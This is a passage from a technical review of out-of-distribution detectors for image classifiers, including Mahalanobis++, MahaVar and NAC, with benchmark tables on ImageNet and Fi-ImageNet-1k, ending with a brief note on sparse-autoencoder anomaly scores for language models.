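The two OOD vectors point in the same direction, but the short one gets a much lower score because shrinking a vector also shrinks its deviation perpendicular to the class mean. The short OOD vector scores as more familiar than the long ID vector, even though the ID vector's direction is much closer to that of the class mean.

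Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the features of OOD images. The longer they made the feature vectors, the easier the images were to detect. The effect also explains why the Mahalanobis detector often accepts black or other single-colour images. These images contain little variation, so they tend to produce small activations and short vectors.

### Rescaling the vectors

Müller and Hein's repair, mentioned earlier, is called Mahalanobis++. It divides every feature vector by its length, both before fitting the Gaussians and at run time:

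ĥ = h / ‖h‖

In the example, the two OOD vectors become identical. Their squared deviation across the mean direction is 0.25, compared with 0.043 for the ID vector, so the detector now ranks the images correctly.

Rescaling also makes the classes' variances more alike. For the transformer SwinV2-B, the mismatch between each class's variance and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on the measure described earlier. With the alarm threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the false alarms came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 before rescaling, so they were less concentrated in classes that the shared covariance fitted badly.

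Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table shows the average FPR95 for some of them:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, transformer | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, convolutional | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| EVA02-L, transformer | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ViT-B16-augreg, transformer | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
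| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The first three networks and ViT-B16-augreg were pretrained on a larger image collection before training on ImageNet. Rescaling helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, which already produces vectors of fairly similar length. Mahalanobis++ was the best of 16 detectors on 30 of the networks.

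Mahalanobis++ also fixed the original detector's failures on simple synthetic images. On 17 sets of these images, the original detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with another transformer. Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all 17 sets with both networks.

On CIFAR-100, rescaling lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%. For a ResNet-18, the rate fell only from 79.5% to 72.9%, so rescaling does not make the detector reliable on every small network.

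Like the nearest-neighbour detector described earlier, Mahalanobis++ discards the overall size of the activations but keeps their relative sizes. Its success suggests that including overall size often makes a Gaussian detector worse, but not that on–off bits would be enough for detection.

### Distances to the other classes

The Mahalanobis detector uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found that the other distances are informative too. An ID image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD image tends to have more even distances. They therefore subtract a multiple of the variance of the distances:

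score(h) = min over c of d_c(ĥ) − α · Var_c[d_c(ĥ)]

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c after rescaling, and α sets the weight of the variance. Suppose there are ten classes and two images, each with a distance of 8 to its nearest class. The first image has a distance of 20 to each of the other nine classes, which gives a variance of 13, and the second has a distance of 14 to each, which gives 3.2. With α = 0.1, their scores are 6.7 and 7.7, so MahaVar rates the second as more unfamiliar, while Mahalanobis++ gives both the same score.

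Kim and Yoon attribute the difference to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, and the class means spread out until every pair is the same distance apart and every class mean is the same distance from the overall mean. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. The output layer's weights also line up with the class means, so the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

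If the collapse were complete, an ID image would have a squared distance of 0 to its own class mean and K² to each of the others, where K is the distance between two means. With C classes, the variance would be

(C − 1)K⁴ / C²

Kim and Yoon prove that the variance stays near this value if the vectors stay close to their class means. They also prove that an OOD image has a lower variance if the angle between its vector and every class mean is large enough. This condition can fail for near-OOD images, whose vectors may point in almost the same direction as the mean of a familiar class. Kim and Yoon prove another result that covers such images, but only under a stronger assumption about how ID vectors deviate from their class means.

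On ImageNet, averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.878 | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 44.7% |
| Variance alone | 0.599 | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement over the original detector comes from rescaling. The variance is a weak signal by itself. Adding it to the nearest distance raised the AUROC by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.003 on ViT-B. C class means can be equally spaced only if there are at least C − 1 dimensions. ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its class means cannot all be equally spaced.

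MahaVar also needs a value for α, which Kim and Yoon chose with validation data that included OOD images. On ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. A ratio-based version without α did about as well as the tuned one on this network.

### When Gaussian detectors lead

The best detector depends strongly on the type of network. In the same experiments, SCALE and ASH, which reshape the activations before computing the energy score, were the best detectors on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, their average AUROCs were only 0.636 and 0.232, probably because they were designed for activations after ReLU and mishandle features that can be positive or negative. MahaVar was the best detector overall on both transformers.

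The training method can change how detectors rank, even when the architecture stays the same. In Müller and Hein's results, the original Mahalanobis detector had the lowest FPR95 of all 16 detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50, but the highest on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls the features of each class together.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied this more systematically with 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. The average AUROC across 21 detectors rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, then fell slightly for more accurate networks. Modern recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blended images, compress the features and make those of ID and OOD images overlap more. Performance fell more for detectors that rely on the network's outputs or on particular activation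 patterns than for those that use the geometry or statistics of the features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors on smaller datasets and identified the group that was statistically indistinguishable from the best in each setting. On convolutional networks, scores based on the raw outputs did best for near-OOD images. Scores that compare a feature vector with the class means or with the boundaries between classes did best for images less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned transformers, the best detectors often measured the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

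Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the leading group in these tests, although it beat the original Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on convolutional networks and 61% on transformers. On ImageNet, however, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more than any other, compared with 6% for the original. The training method also mattered, as the original entered the leading group on far-OOD images when a convolutional network had been trained with an option to abstain.

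Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would work best from measurements of neural collapse, without using any OOD images. A predictor fitted to one type of convolutional network produced useful shortlists for another. On 47 ImageNet networks, its shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same length, so an engineer with a large network cannot yet choose a detector this way.

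Even a well-chosen Gaussian detector depends on statistics from clean training images. When Lee and colleagues corrupted both the ID and the OOD images in an ImageNet test in 2026, the AUROC of detectors that use such statistics, including the Mahalanobis detector, fell to about 0.5. The features still contained enough information to separate the two groups well along the line between the average ID and average OOD vectors. But finding that line requires knowing which images are OOD, or estimating the line from the incoming images. A list of binary patterns from clean images would probably become outdated in the same way.

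### A histogram for every neuron

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, criticised binary states because they discard most of each neuron's distribution. Their detector, NAC, keeps a histogram instead. It works in four steps:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient that shows how strongly the neuron affects the network's confidence, then squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the neuron's state.
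2. Divide the range into intervals, typically 50, and record how often training images produce a state in each one.
3. For a new image, give each neuron a coverage score of min(κ, r)/r, where κ is the density of training states in the interval and r is the density that counts as full coverage.
4. Average the scores over the neurons in each layer and add up the layers. A low total marks the image as OOD.

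With r = 1, a state with a density of 0.3 scores 0.3, and any state with a density above 1 scores 1. A histogram can represent a gap that a single Gaussian would fill. For example, if a neuron's state is always near 0.2 or 0.8, a state of 0.5 scores 0. But NAC scores each neuron separately, like the per-neuron Gaussian monitor, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary states. Its memory use does not grow with the training set. Liu and colleagues built the histograms for ResNet-50 from only 1,000 images.

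Their experiments provide less evidence about binary patterns than the criticism suggests. Reducing the intervals from 50 to 10 raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 only from 23.5% to 25.2%, while using 1,000 raised it to 40.4%. Fairly coarse intervals were therefore enough, but they did not test two intervals, which would have allowed a comparison with on–off bits. The gradient mattered much more. In one ImageNet test, adding it to the activations lowered the FPR95 from 35.7% to 16.6%.

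On three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet, NAC averaged an AUROC of 0.953 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.742 for the original Mahalanobis detector. With ViT-B/16, NAC averaged 0.932 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.926, although the Mahalanobis detector scored higher on two of the three datasets.

NAC has done worse on a newer, harder test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were labelled with an ImageNet class but show something outside its 1,000 classes. Many show close relatives of a known class, such as a different breed or species. The images come from the same source as the ID data, so a detector cannot succeed by detecting a difference in style.

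| Network | NAC, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis++, AUROC | NAC, FPR95 | Mahalanobis++, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 96.6% | 82.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.770 | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.680 | 0.812 | 0.831 | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.803 | 73.0% | 69.0% |
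| DINOv2-g | 0.710 | 0.744 | 0.741 | 74.8% | 70.1% |
| EVA02-L | 0.700 | 0.833 | 0.838 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.763 | 78.2% | 74.8% |

Both Mahalanobis detectors had a higher AUROC than NAC on all eight networks. On SwinV2-B, NAC had the lowest FPR95 of the 21 detectors tested, but many of the FPR95 differences in the table are small. With only 655 OOD images, each FPR95 value has a margin of error of up to 3.9 percentage points.

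No detector did well on these images. The lowest FPR95 on any of the eight networks was 64.4%, for a version of Mahalanobis++ that uses the relative distance. A vision-language model, which can compare images with written labels, had an FPR95 of about 51% when it also had a list of similar classes outside ImageNet. For comparison, the best detector on EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, the set of photographs from outside ImageNet.

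### The missing binary results

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22, but none of these detectors compares binary patterns. The three studies therefore don't show how the NAP detector would compare with Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet, and its absence from them is not evidence that it fails on large networks.

GELU cannot be the only obstacle to running the NAP detector on large classifiers, because ResNet-50 uses ReLU and appears in many ImageNet benchmarks. The detector's existing definition of a bit would work on ResNet-50, and storing the patterns for a layer of 2,048 channels would take about 330 megabytes. NAC's results are a poor substitute because NAC uses gradients and ignores combinations of neurons, whereas the NAP detector compares whole patterns.

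For language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a score based on which features of a sparse autoencoder are on or off. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Most features are exactly zero for any given input, which restores a clear off state. The score counts the features active on a new input that were never active on trusted data. If trusted inputs activated only features 1, 2 and 5, an input that activates 2, 5 and 9 scores 1. An input that activates 1, 2 and 5 together for the first time scores 0, although its Hamming distance to every stored pattern would be above zero.
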